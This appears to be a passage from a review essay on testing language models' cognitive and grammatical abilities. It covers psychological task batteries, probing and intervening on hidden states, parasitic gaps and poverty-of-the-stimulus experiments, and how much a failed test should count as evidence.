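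*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of errors. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and compared the results with published data from people. The tasks included the n-back memory task and the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "blue" in a different colour, such as red, and have to name the colour and ignore the word. For the Stroop task, the models received the colour as a written label.

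| Measure | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: gave the word instead of the colour when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| 2-back: said "match" to an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Repeated nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Repeated three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

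If a study reported only the direction of each effect, the models would look human-like. Conflict made the Stroop task harder for both models and people, and repeating digits backwards was harder for both than repeating them forwards. In the 2-back task, both mistook lures (near misses) for matches more often than they did other letters. The table shows how much their behaviour differed despite these similarities. For comparison, most adults can easily reverse three digits, but few can repeat nine.

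Some of these differences come from the tests themselves. The digits stayed in the models' input, so repeating nine of them required no memory. No people took the text versions of the tests, and naming a written label differs from naming a colour on a screen. The averages also include some very small models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters and no built-in reasoning step, the extra Stroop interference was small and no longer statistically reliable, but the excess of false matches in the 2-back task remained.

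Even those false matches may not show how the models compare letters. In Gong's n-back study, where the earlier answers in the input were all correct, models wrongly accepted only about 4% of ordinary non-matches. In CogBattery, the models saw their own earlier answers, so copying earlier mistakes could account for part of the higher rate of false matches. The two studies also tested different models.

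The betting task shows how easily an error pattern can mislead. Models sorted strings of letters by an unstated grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B always bet low even though it was right 87% of the time, which looks as if it had no insight into its own accuracy. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and switched which letter meant the larger bet. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The bets mostly reflected a preference for a label, so they did not measure confidence.

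Researchers can also ask for the rule along with the answer. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a test in which people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, worked out how one coloured grid turns into another. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules used properties of those numbers, which people, who saw colours, could not have done. The models' stated rules nearly always matched the grids they produced. This is some evidence that the models used those rules to produce the grids, but a rule invented afterwards to fit the grid would also match.

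### Reading a model's internal states

Hou and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in their answers to general knowledge questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means that confidence is uninformative. People scored 71% and the models 57%. When the researchers instead used the probabilities that 41 of the models gave to the two possible answers, those models scored 76%. The probabilities contained information about which answers were right that the models' stated confidence hardly reflected.

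The same can happen with grammar. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of testing a model on minimal pairs: asking it which sentence is better, measuring the probabilities of both sentences, and training a probe on its hidden states. The paper calls the last method "neurolinguistic" because it resembles brain research in which a program learns to tell from a person's neural activity what they are hearing.

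They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The probe learned from labelled examples, and they tested it on sentences it had not seen. Since a probe can sometimes do well without any useful information, they also trained one on random numbers in place of the hidden states, and corrected the score accordingly:

corrected score = p × (1 + (0.5 − r) / 0.5)

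Here p is the probe's score with the hidden states and r is its score with random numbers. If p is 0.95 and r is 0.55, the corrected score is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

On the syntax tests, the average score was 97% with the probe and 56% with questions, and measuring probabilities directly gave a score in between. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat versions answered questions about grammar better than base versions, but the probe's scores were about the same for both. Post-training apparently made the models better at answering questions without teaching them more grammar.

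He et al. suggest that the probe could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for what a model knows, but this claim is too strong. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the questions put to the model included none. If the hidden states record which words a sentence contains, the probe may also have learned something other than grammar, such as regularities that come from BLiMP's hand-written rules. The control with random numbers would not detect this, because random numbers contain no information about words. The probes of Wang et al. and of Li and Kim are better evidence, because they worked on kinds of sentences they had not been trained on.

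### Changing the internal states

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a model's states. Suppose those states record that "keys" is plural in "The keys to the cabinet", but the model makes its verb agree with the nearest noun. A probe would find the subject's number every time, and the model would still write "is". Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find features in a network that contribute little to its behavior.

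To find out whether a model uses information in its hidden states, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, train a probe to read some property from the hidden states, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. They then alter a hidden state just enough for the probe to give the opposite reading, put the altered state back, and let the model finish its computation. If the model uses this information to choose verbs, it should now follow "The chicken" with "cross" instead of "crosses".

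The model should also ignore changes that don't matter. In "Orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", the phrase between the commas has no effect on the verb. Davies and colleagues measure competence as the average agreement between the model's answers and those given by the correct rule, across many changes of both kinds. Suppose a researcher makes five changes to the number of the subject and five that add or remove a phrase between the commas. If the model's verb changes in four of the first five cases and stays the same in three of the other five, the score is (4 + 3)/10, or 0.7.

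Interventions can fail as well. An earlier method deleted everything in BERT's hidden states that a simple probe could use to identify a property, such as a word's part of speech. Later layers often recovered the property, probably because BERT had also stored it in a form the probe could not read. If a model's answers stay the same after a deletion, the model may not use the information, or the deletion may have been incomplete. If the answers change, the intervention may have damaged something else. Davies and colleagues' method works with more complex probes, which helps with incomplete deletion. They tested it on relations between word meanings in BERT and RoBERTa, so their example about verbs is an illustration rather than a finding.

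Even so, a successful intervention can give evidence that a model uses certain information to reach its answer, which a probe alone cannot. In Gong's n-back study, weakening the information about competing letters improved the models' performance.

A similar experiment for grammar could build on Li and Kim's probe, which found a direction in the hidden states that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A researcher could shift an ungrammatical sentence's state along that direction and ask the model whether the sentence is correct. If this changed the answer to "yes", and similar shifts in random directions did not, the model would probably be using this information in its judgments.

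### Does a non-human method count?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has the ability being tested if these checks show that it gets the right answers by a method no person uses.

Millière and Rathkopf think a model can have an ability even if its method differs from ours. They call the assumption that such a method must lack generality "mechanistic chauvinism". A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different one, whereas a program that has memorised a long list of sums cannot, because it fails on any sum that isn't on the list. On this view, Hans could not do arithmetic because the horse's method failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, not because it was unlike a human method. They also argue that human abilities are a good starting point for research but should not define what counts as an ability, because that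 would settle the question before anyone ran an experiment.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, stress the opposite mistake, which they call the "ascription fallacy". Someone commits it by concluding from human-level behaviour that a system works as people do, and then explaining its behaviour with theories about people. Similarly, studying an aeroplane's engines won't explain how a bird flies. The paper's main target is Centaur, the model trained to predict people's answers in psychological experiments. The researchers argue that, because of this training, its success at predicting those answers is no evidence of a human-like mechanism.

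An experiment on a standard decision-making task supports this. Other language models, given a description of the task but no special training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If several differently trained systems fit the data equally well, the fit can't show which of them, if any, works like a person.

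The two positions are partly compatible, because a model could be able to do something without doing it as people do. Millière and Rathkopf do not say that a general method must resemble ours, and Da Pelo and colleagues do not deny that models perform well. They disagree about the word "cognitive", which Da Pelo and colleagues would reserve for systems whose internal workings help explain human thought. That standard makes sense for a theory of human psychology, but it is too strict for deciding whether a model can solve analogies. The better test of that ability is whether the model's method still works on new kinds of problem.

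GPT-4's use of code is hard to judge even by that test. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't need to write a program to find a letter's place in a list. If counting is separate from analogical reasoning, the code is an aid like pen and paper, and the model should be judged on its choice of rule. GPT-4 applied the right rules in a second scrambled alphabet, which is evidence of a general method. But it usually misjudged the step when it had to extend a sequence by two places, so its method was not as general as the rule it was supposed to find, though more general than memorised alphabetical sequences would allow.

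## What a failure shows

When GPT-4 misjudged the step in a scrambled alphabet, some researchers blamed its reasoning and others blamed its counting, though both accepted the score. Researchers in this field often disagree about the cause of a score because it depends on much more than the ability the test is meant to measure.

### What else has to go right

A model that has learned a rule of grammar can still fail a test of it. To pass, the model has to interpret the instructions as the experimenter intended, and its written answer or pair of probabilities has to reflect what it has learned. The scoring has to count correct answers as correct. The linking assumption, that probability tracks grammaticality in the chosen sentences, also has to hold. A failure shows that the model hasn't learned the rule or that at least one of these conditions wasn't met, but not which. Philosophers of science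 call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and it affects every experiment.

Small doubts about each part add up. Suppose each of these four conditions holds with a probability of 88%, independently of the others. A model that has the ability then passes with a probability of

0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60.

To raise this to 95%, each condition would have to hold about 98.7% of the time.

### How far a failure should change one's mind

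Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model has the ability. A model that has it passes with probability p. A model that lacks it passes with probability q, through luck or a shortcut. Bayes' rule then gives

P(able | failed) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − q))

P(able | passed) = p / (p + q)

All the numbers below are illustrative:

| Able model passes (p) | Unable model passes (q) | Chance of ability after a failure | Chance of ability after a success |
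| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 9% | 66% |

The first two rows differ only in how reliably models with the ability pass the test. This difference hardly affects what a success shows, but it affects failures a great deal. A failure nearly settles whether a model has the ability if models with the ability pass reliably, and otherwise leaves the question open. In the third row, half of the models without the ability pass by using a shortcut, so a success is weaker evidence than a failure.

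Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Three independent failures on the test in the first row would leave an 8% chance that the model has the ability. But if the model fails because it misunderstands the question, asking the same question three times is no better than asking it once.

How confident someone should be in the ability after a failure also depends on how confident they were before the test. On the test in the first row, someone who was 90% sure of the ability should still be 80% sure after a failure, while someone who gave it a 10% chance should now give it 5%. On the test in the second row, the same two people should end up at 33% and 1%.

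A failure can also change how we interpret an earlier success. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor may then suspect that the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call this reasoning the "robustness strategy" when critics use it against language models. In the terms above, the new failure suggests that q was higher on the original test than it had seemed.

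They accept the strategy in principle, but only where no other explanation of the failure is equally good. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", even when they know that the ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer, which doesn't by itself show that they lacked this knowledge.

### Two opposite rules

Two well-known arguments about models seem to contradict each other. One is that a success proves something and a failure proves little, and the other is the reverse.

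The first comes from Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, the source of the claim that positive results from models mean more than negative ones. To find out what a child needs in order to learn a language, they propose taking a suspected advantage away from a model and seeing whether it still learns. For example, researchers could remove every sentence with three levels of embedding, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", from the training text, and then test whether the model prefers "lives" to "live" in such sentences.

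If a model learns a grammatical rule from text without the sentences thought to teach it, and has no other advantage over a child, then children don't need to hear those sentences either. If the model fails, the missing sentences may not be the reason, because it also lacks much else that children have, such as sight, touch, intonation and people to talk to. A failure would apply to children only if the model had every advantage a child has. Researchers can easily remove sentences from the training text, but they can't give a model a child's other experiences, so in practice successes are more useful than failures.

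The opposite rule comes from Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They find that researchers often reason, in effect, as follows:

- If a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
- This model's output correlates with it.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

Guest and Martin object that the first step is backwards. If a model does what humans do, its output should correlate with theirs, but other mechanisms could produce the same correlation. A mechanical clock and a digital clock can show the same time, but opening one reveals nothing about how the other works. Once the first step is reversed, a mismatch refutes the claim that the model does what humans do, but a match doesn't prove it.

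They also complain that researchers treat failures too leniently. When tiny changes to a picture make a network label a panda as a gibbon, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs better training, not that it is unlike a person. Evelina Leivada and other critics of Hu, Mahowald and colleagues applied the argument to language models, pointing out that a clock that shows the right time may not be working.

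The two rules are compatible because they apply to different questions. Warstadt and Bowman ask whether something is possible, and one example is enough to prove that it is. For instance, Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, calls language models an "existence proof" that a system can learn grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories, in a commentary published in 2026 with the article by Futrell and Mahowald. Guest and Martin ask whether a model works as people do. The claim that it does covers all its relevant behaviour, so one real exception refutes it and no single success can prove it.

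Neither rule removes the problem of the bundle. A mismatch is evidence that the model is unlike people only if both took equivalent tests. A match is some evidence that they are alike if few other mechanisms would have produced it. Guest and Martin accept that data can support a model, but object to treating a match as enough.

### From one failed run to a wrong theory

Reports of failures often move from a narrow conclusion to a much broader one. Each step needs its own evidence:

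| Conclusion | What it requires besides the failure |
| --- | --- |
| This run failed | Correct scoring |
| This model lacks the ability | Evidence that the rest of the bundle held |
| This kind of learner cannot acquire the ability from such data | Failures by many versions of the learner, with different sizes, random seeds and training methods |
| The theory that predicted success is wrong | A reason to think that the theory's own learner would fail where the model did |

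For example, to turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, English speakers move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and ask "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Both rules give the right answer for simple sentences.

A model can fail to learn a rule even when its training data contain enough information to learn it. In 2018, researchers trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned to rely on word order instead of the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 study in which another team used the same dataset with a different training objective, and its models learned the structural rule.

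### A gap that needs another gap

Chomsky and others have long argued that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules and must therefore be born with some knowledge of what a grammar can be like. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Researchers can use language models to test it, and the most detailed dispute is about question words and the gaps they fill.

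In 2024, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported that models do well on many ordinary sentences of this type and on islands, where gaps are not allowed. They concluded that learning these rules may not require innate knowledge of them. The same year, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested rarer constructions and drew the opposite conclusion from the models' failures.

One of these constructions is the parasitic gap. In "Which report did you file without reading?", "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading". The second gap is acceptable only because of the first. Lan and colleagues used a harder version, "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon." This means that John's talking to a certain person will annoy that same person. It is grammatical, though hard to read. Adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical. The researchers measured GPT-2's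 surprisal at the first word that differs, which is "soon" in one sentence and "you" in the other. They scored the results in two ways:

Direct score = S(you | who …) − S(soon | who …)

Corrected score = direct score − (S(you | that …) − S(soon | that …))

The corrected score uses two more sentences, which begin "I know that John's talking to Mary is about to annoy". This score is the same interaction that Wilcox, Levy and colleagues used in 2018. In both cases, a score above zero counts as a success.

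GPT-2 succeeded on 5.6% of the items by the direct score and on 68.8% by the corrected one. An invented example shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose that after "who", "you" has a surprisal of 4 bits and "soon" has 9, while after "that", "you" has 3 and "soon" has 11. The direct score is 4 − 9 = −5, which is a failure. The corrected score is −5 − (3 − 11) = 3, which is a success. Compared with "that", "who" makes "soon" more likely and "you" less likely, as it should, but "you" is still more likely than "soon".

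A model that had learned nothing about parasitic gaps would get about half the items right by the direct score if nothing else favoured either word. A result of 5.6% therefore means that something strongly favours "you", and the most obvious candidate is how common "you" is after "annoy". The direct score still matters, because a speaker with a firm rule should almost never expect "you" here. GPT-2's failure is evidence that it has learned the construction only weakly, not that it has learned nothing about it.

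Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, blame the sentences instead. "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which changes the structure. They removed the items with this ambiguity and then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon":

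| Test sentences | Number of items | Success by direct score | Success by corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Without the ambiguous items | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New | 10 | 60% | 80% |

The improvement from 5.6% to 60% is too large to be luck, but it may come from the choice of words rather than from better sentences. The original items used "you", "us" or "Kim" as the extra object, while the new ones use only names such as "Anna". A particular name is much less common than "you", and this alone would raise the direct score. The corrected score, which allows for word frequency, rose much less, from 68.8% to 8 out of 10. GPT-2 would do at least that well about 35% of the time even if its true success rate were still 68.8%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the scoring method matters than that the original sentences were at fault.

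Newer models do better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgments of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and good in Norwegian. This result refutes any claim that language models cannot handle the construction, but it doesn't show whether a learner could acquire it from the amount of language a child hears, which is what Lan and colleagues asked.

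### Models as stand-ins for a theory

Lan, Chemla and Katzir returned to that question with Ziv in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv et al., 2026). They reject the idea that a language model is itself a theory of the human mind. They consider a more cautious idea, the "Proxy View", that a model can stand in for a theory that gives children less innate knowledge of grammar than Chomsky's tradition does. If the model learns a rule from a realistic amount of text, this suggests that the learner that theory describes could too.

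They tested eight models on parasitic gaps and two other constructions. In one of those two, a question word belongs to two clauses, as in "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" The other is a restriction on "that", which allows "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "\*Who did you say that loves Sue?"

The restriction on "that" is a good case for the poverty of the stimulus, because children hear almost nothing that could teach it. Ziv and colleagues cite a count of 11,308 utterances to children. None contained the ungrammatical pattern, but only two contained its grammatical counterpart, which has "that" in the same place but asks about something other than the subject. A child could hardly notice that the ungrammatical pattern was missing when the grammatical one was so rare.

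Seven of the eight models preferred the ungrammatical version in the great majority of pairs. Some of the seven were trained on 8.6 to 100 million tokens, which Ziv and colleagues equate with 10 months to 9 years of a child's experience. The seven also included BERT and GPT-2, which had the equivalent of centuries. Only a Llama 3.2 model, trained on about 9 trillion tokens, did better. In a footnote, the researchers say that recent versions of ChatGPT also seem to handle the restriction on "that". They suggest several possible reasons, including that ChatGPT's training text may have contained linguistics papers about the restriction.

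Ziv and colleagues call their criterion extremely lenient because even a tiny preference for the grammatical word counts. But it is a direct score, so it has the problem described above. For the restriction on "that", they compare the probabilities of a verb and a noun after "Who did you say that". Their verbs include very common words such as "are" and "have", while their nouns include "scientists" and "parents". A fairer test would also use the versions without "that", where both words are grammatical, and measure how much "that" lowers the probability of the verb relative to the noun.

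The failures of BERT and GPT-2 suggest that a large amount of text is not enough by itself. Llama's success suggests that a model of this general type can learn at least an approximation of the constructions. Together, these results are evidence that such models learn the constructions very inefficiently. Even if the scores were beyond dispute, they would be much weaker evidence about an unspecified theory whose learner might also use meaning, conversation or a better method of learning.

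Ziv and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They complain that supporters of the Proxy View never specify the theory that the models stand for, and they ask for enough detail to test it. They reasonably conclude that, for these constructions, current models provide no support for such a theory. They would need the missing details to support their stronger suggestion that the learner described by the theory would also fail.

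### Learning without direct examples

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) made the training data part of the experiment. They developed PoSH-Bench, which tests islands, questions and two other rules. One concerns reflexives, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself" (not "himself"). The other concerns "wanna", which is possible in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "\*Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the person who should laugh.

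They trained models on 10 to 50 million words of conversation, subtitles and simple stories after removing the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. These are the accuracies of a transformer and a 5-gram model after training on 50 million words, with the original GPT-2 for comparison:

| | Transformer | 5-gram model | Original GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Islands | 72.2% | 61.4% | 95.1% |
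| Questions | 53.8% | 56.9% | 78.7% |
| Reflexives | 65.1% | 43.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 84.9% | 74.6% | 43.6% |

The transformer scored significantly above chance on all four rules, and Yang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of such rules need not come from innate syntax. The result for reflexives supports this conclusion best, because the 5-gram model did worse than chance there. On questions, the 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer, so those results do not support the conclusion. Much of the success on "wanna" may also come from short word sequences, because a 5-gram model can cover a whole five-word question.

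GPT-2's score on "wanna" shows how a model's failure can depend on its training text. GPT-2 scored highest of the three models on everything else but below chance here. Yang and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it trained mostly on written text, where "wanna" is rare. Their own models also did badly on "wanna" when they trained on Wikipedia. The same architecture did well with more speech in its training text, so GPT-2's score alone does not show that such models cannot learn the rule.

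The researchers then tried giving small transformers some of the learning biases that children might have. They trained one on nested brackets before English, guided another's attention with syntactic trees, and weighted a third's attention toward recent words at first. These changes improved scores on broad tests of grammar but did not consistently help with the four rules. This is evidence against these three remedies, but it leaves open whether children have some other bias or learn from something that isn't in the text.

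GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine parts of the benchmark, so badly made test sentences are unlikely to have caused the smaller models' failures. However, GPT-5.4's training is not evidence of what a child could learn.

### When learning too much counts as failure

A model can also fail to resemble people by learning something they supposedly cannot. No known language has a rule such as "reverse the sentence from a random point onward". If a model learned such an "impossible" language as easily as English, it would seem to lack whatever constrains human languages.

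Ziv and colleagues trained transformers on real and altered versions of several languages and compared how well the models predicted new text. Partly reversed English, Italian and Russian were harder to predict than the real languages, as we would expect if models share human limits. But when the researchers swapped the first and third words of every sentence, the altered version was easier to predict than the real one in all four languages they tried.

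Some comparisons between languages also went the wrong way, with altered Italian easier than real English. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the texts kept only the 50,000 most common words of each language and replaced every other word with the same marker. A language with many different word forms would have more of these markers, which may make its text easier to predict. Ziv and colleagues call inferences from this experiment "particularly weak", because ease of learning is only one influence on which languages exist.

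In their 2026 commentary, Johan Bolhuis, Andrea Moro and two colleagues argue that language models reveal nothing about how children learn, because the models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people may do the same. In a 2003 study, participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same study for its brain scans, which showed different activity for the impossible rules. If both sides are right, the participants performed similarly on the two versions but used different mechanisms, as in the case of the two clocks.

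### What makes a negative result strong

A failure is strong evidence when an able model would almost certainly have passed. Researchers can do several things to make this more likely.

The most useful check is whether the model passes an easier task in the same format. GPT-2 does well on ordinary question-word dependencies when researchers measure its surprisal, so its trouble with parasitic gaps cannot mean that surprisal never reveals such knowledge. Ideally, researchers make the task harder in small steps. If a model passes the first three steps and fails the fourth, they can examine what the fourth added. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, similarly advise researchers to vary the test conditions systematically until they find the source of a failure.

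A test also needs enough items. Suppose a model gets 70% of minimal pairs right in the long run. With 10 pairs, it would have to get 9 right to do significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level, which would happen only 15% of the time. With 100 pairs, it would do significantly better than chance about 99% of the time. A report that a model "did not differ from chance" on 10 pairs is therefore almost no evidence that the model was guessing. Thousands of sentences from one template may not help much, because they can all share the same flaw, such as the word "you".

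Testing a model with several readouts makes it less likely that a failure comes from the readout itself. If a model's judgments, its probabilities and a probe of its hidden states all miss a distinction, anyone who claims the model has learned it must explain three failures instead of one. A model that scores far below chance is following some other cue, and the researcher should find out which.

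Finally, people should take the same test. In another of the commentaries, Bjarki Ármannsson, Iris Edda Nowenstein and Einar Freyr Sigurðsson describe a study of Icelandic that did this. In the Icelandic for "She is a good doctor", the adjective is masculine because the word for "doctor" is masculine, even though the subject is a woman. Native speakers accepted 99% of the sentences that followed this rule and 0.3% of those that broke it. The best model of 2024 was right 57% of the time, and nearly all the others fell below chance, often preferring an adjective that agreed with the subject.

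A lack of text doesn't easily explain the failure either. The researchers found no exceptions to the rule in a large collection of Icelandic text, and they estimate that children know the rule after hearing at most 20 million words. The largest collection available online has about 2.6 billion words. Since the human figures come from judgments of sentences, the most useful next step would be to measure the models' probabilities on matched pairs. If the models failed that test too, the result would be among the strongest of its kind.

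### Which results reach readers

Readers see only the results that researchers choose to report. Suppose 100 teams test models that all lack an ability, and 10 of the models pass by luck. If the teams publish all 10 successes but only one in five of the 90 failures, readers see 10 successes and 18 failures. The success rate then seems to be about 36%, when it is actually 10%.

In other fields, researchers usually worry that failures go unpublished. This may have happened with infants' rule learning, where 91 earlier studies found, on average, a preference for novelty, but a much larger study by Visser and colleagues found none. With language models, there is pressure to publish failures as well as successes, because a surprising failure by a famous chatbot also attracts attention.

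Researchers can also easily select results within a single study, since trying another prompt takes seconds. If a model without the ability has a 10% chance of passing with any given prompt, it will pass with at least one of 10 prompts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a model with the ability has a 60% chance of passing with each prompt, someone who tries three will find at least one failure 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). These figures assume that the prompts pass or fail independently. Researchers can guard against selective reporting by choosing the prompts and the criterion in advance and reporting every result.

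### Failures that later models overturned

Many of the failures in this field did not last. Training on next-word prediction turned out to be enough for models to learn subject-verb agreement, and later models solved all the comprehension puzzles that most chatbots had failed in 2023. The error in the original conclusion depends on which model later succeeds. If the same model passes a better test, as the davinci models did on grammar, the researchers were wrong to say that it lacked the ability. If only a new model passes, they may still have been right about the old one, but wrong to extend the conclusion to language models in general.

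In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald warn against what they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", the idea that the limits of current models are the limits of the whole approach. Their example is Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 criticism of an early neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Much of that criticism concerned the network's odd way of representing sounds. Futrell and Mahowald consider this criticism valid but point out that later networks did not use that representation.

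Futrell and Mahowald also tried one of the items that other commentators had used as evidence against models. The question was whether a sentence made up entirely of forms of the invented word "glart" is grammatical if the word can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it depended on whether "glart" takes its subject and object in the same order as "please". Futrell and Mahowald say that even professional linguists might not know how to answer. They do not recommend judging models by single prompts, and one correct answer is weak evidence, but it shows how quickly such an example can go out of date.

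Past reversals do not mean every failure will disappear. For example, larger models have become worse at predicting reading times. And if supporters can answer every failure by pointing to a future model, no failure will ever count against their view. Futrell and Mahowald accept that it would be informative if some structures proved impossible to learn from the amount of language a person hears. Forming questions is currently a good candidate. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, transformers got 56% of the question pairs right after training on 10 million words and 52% after 100 million.
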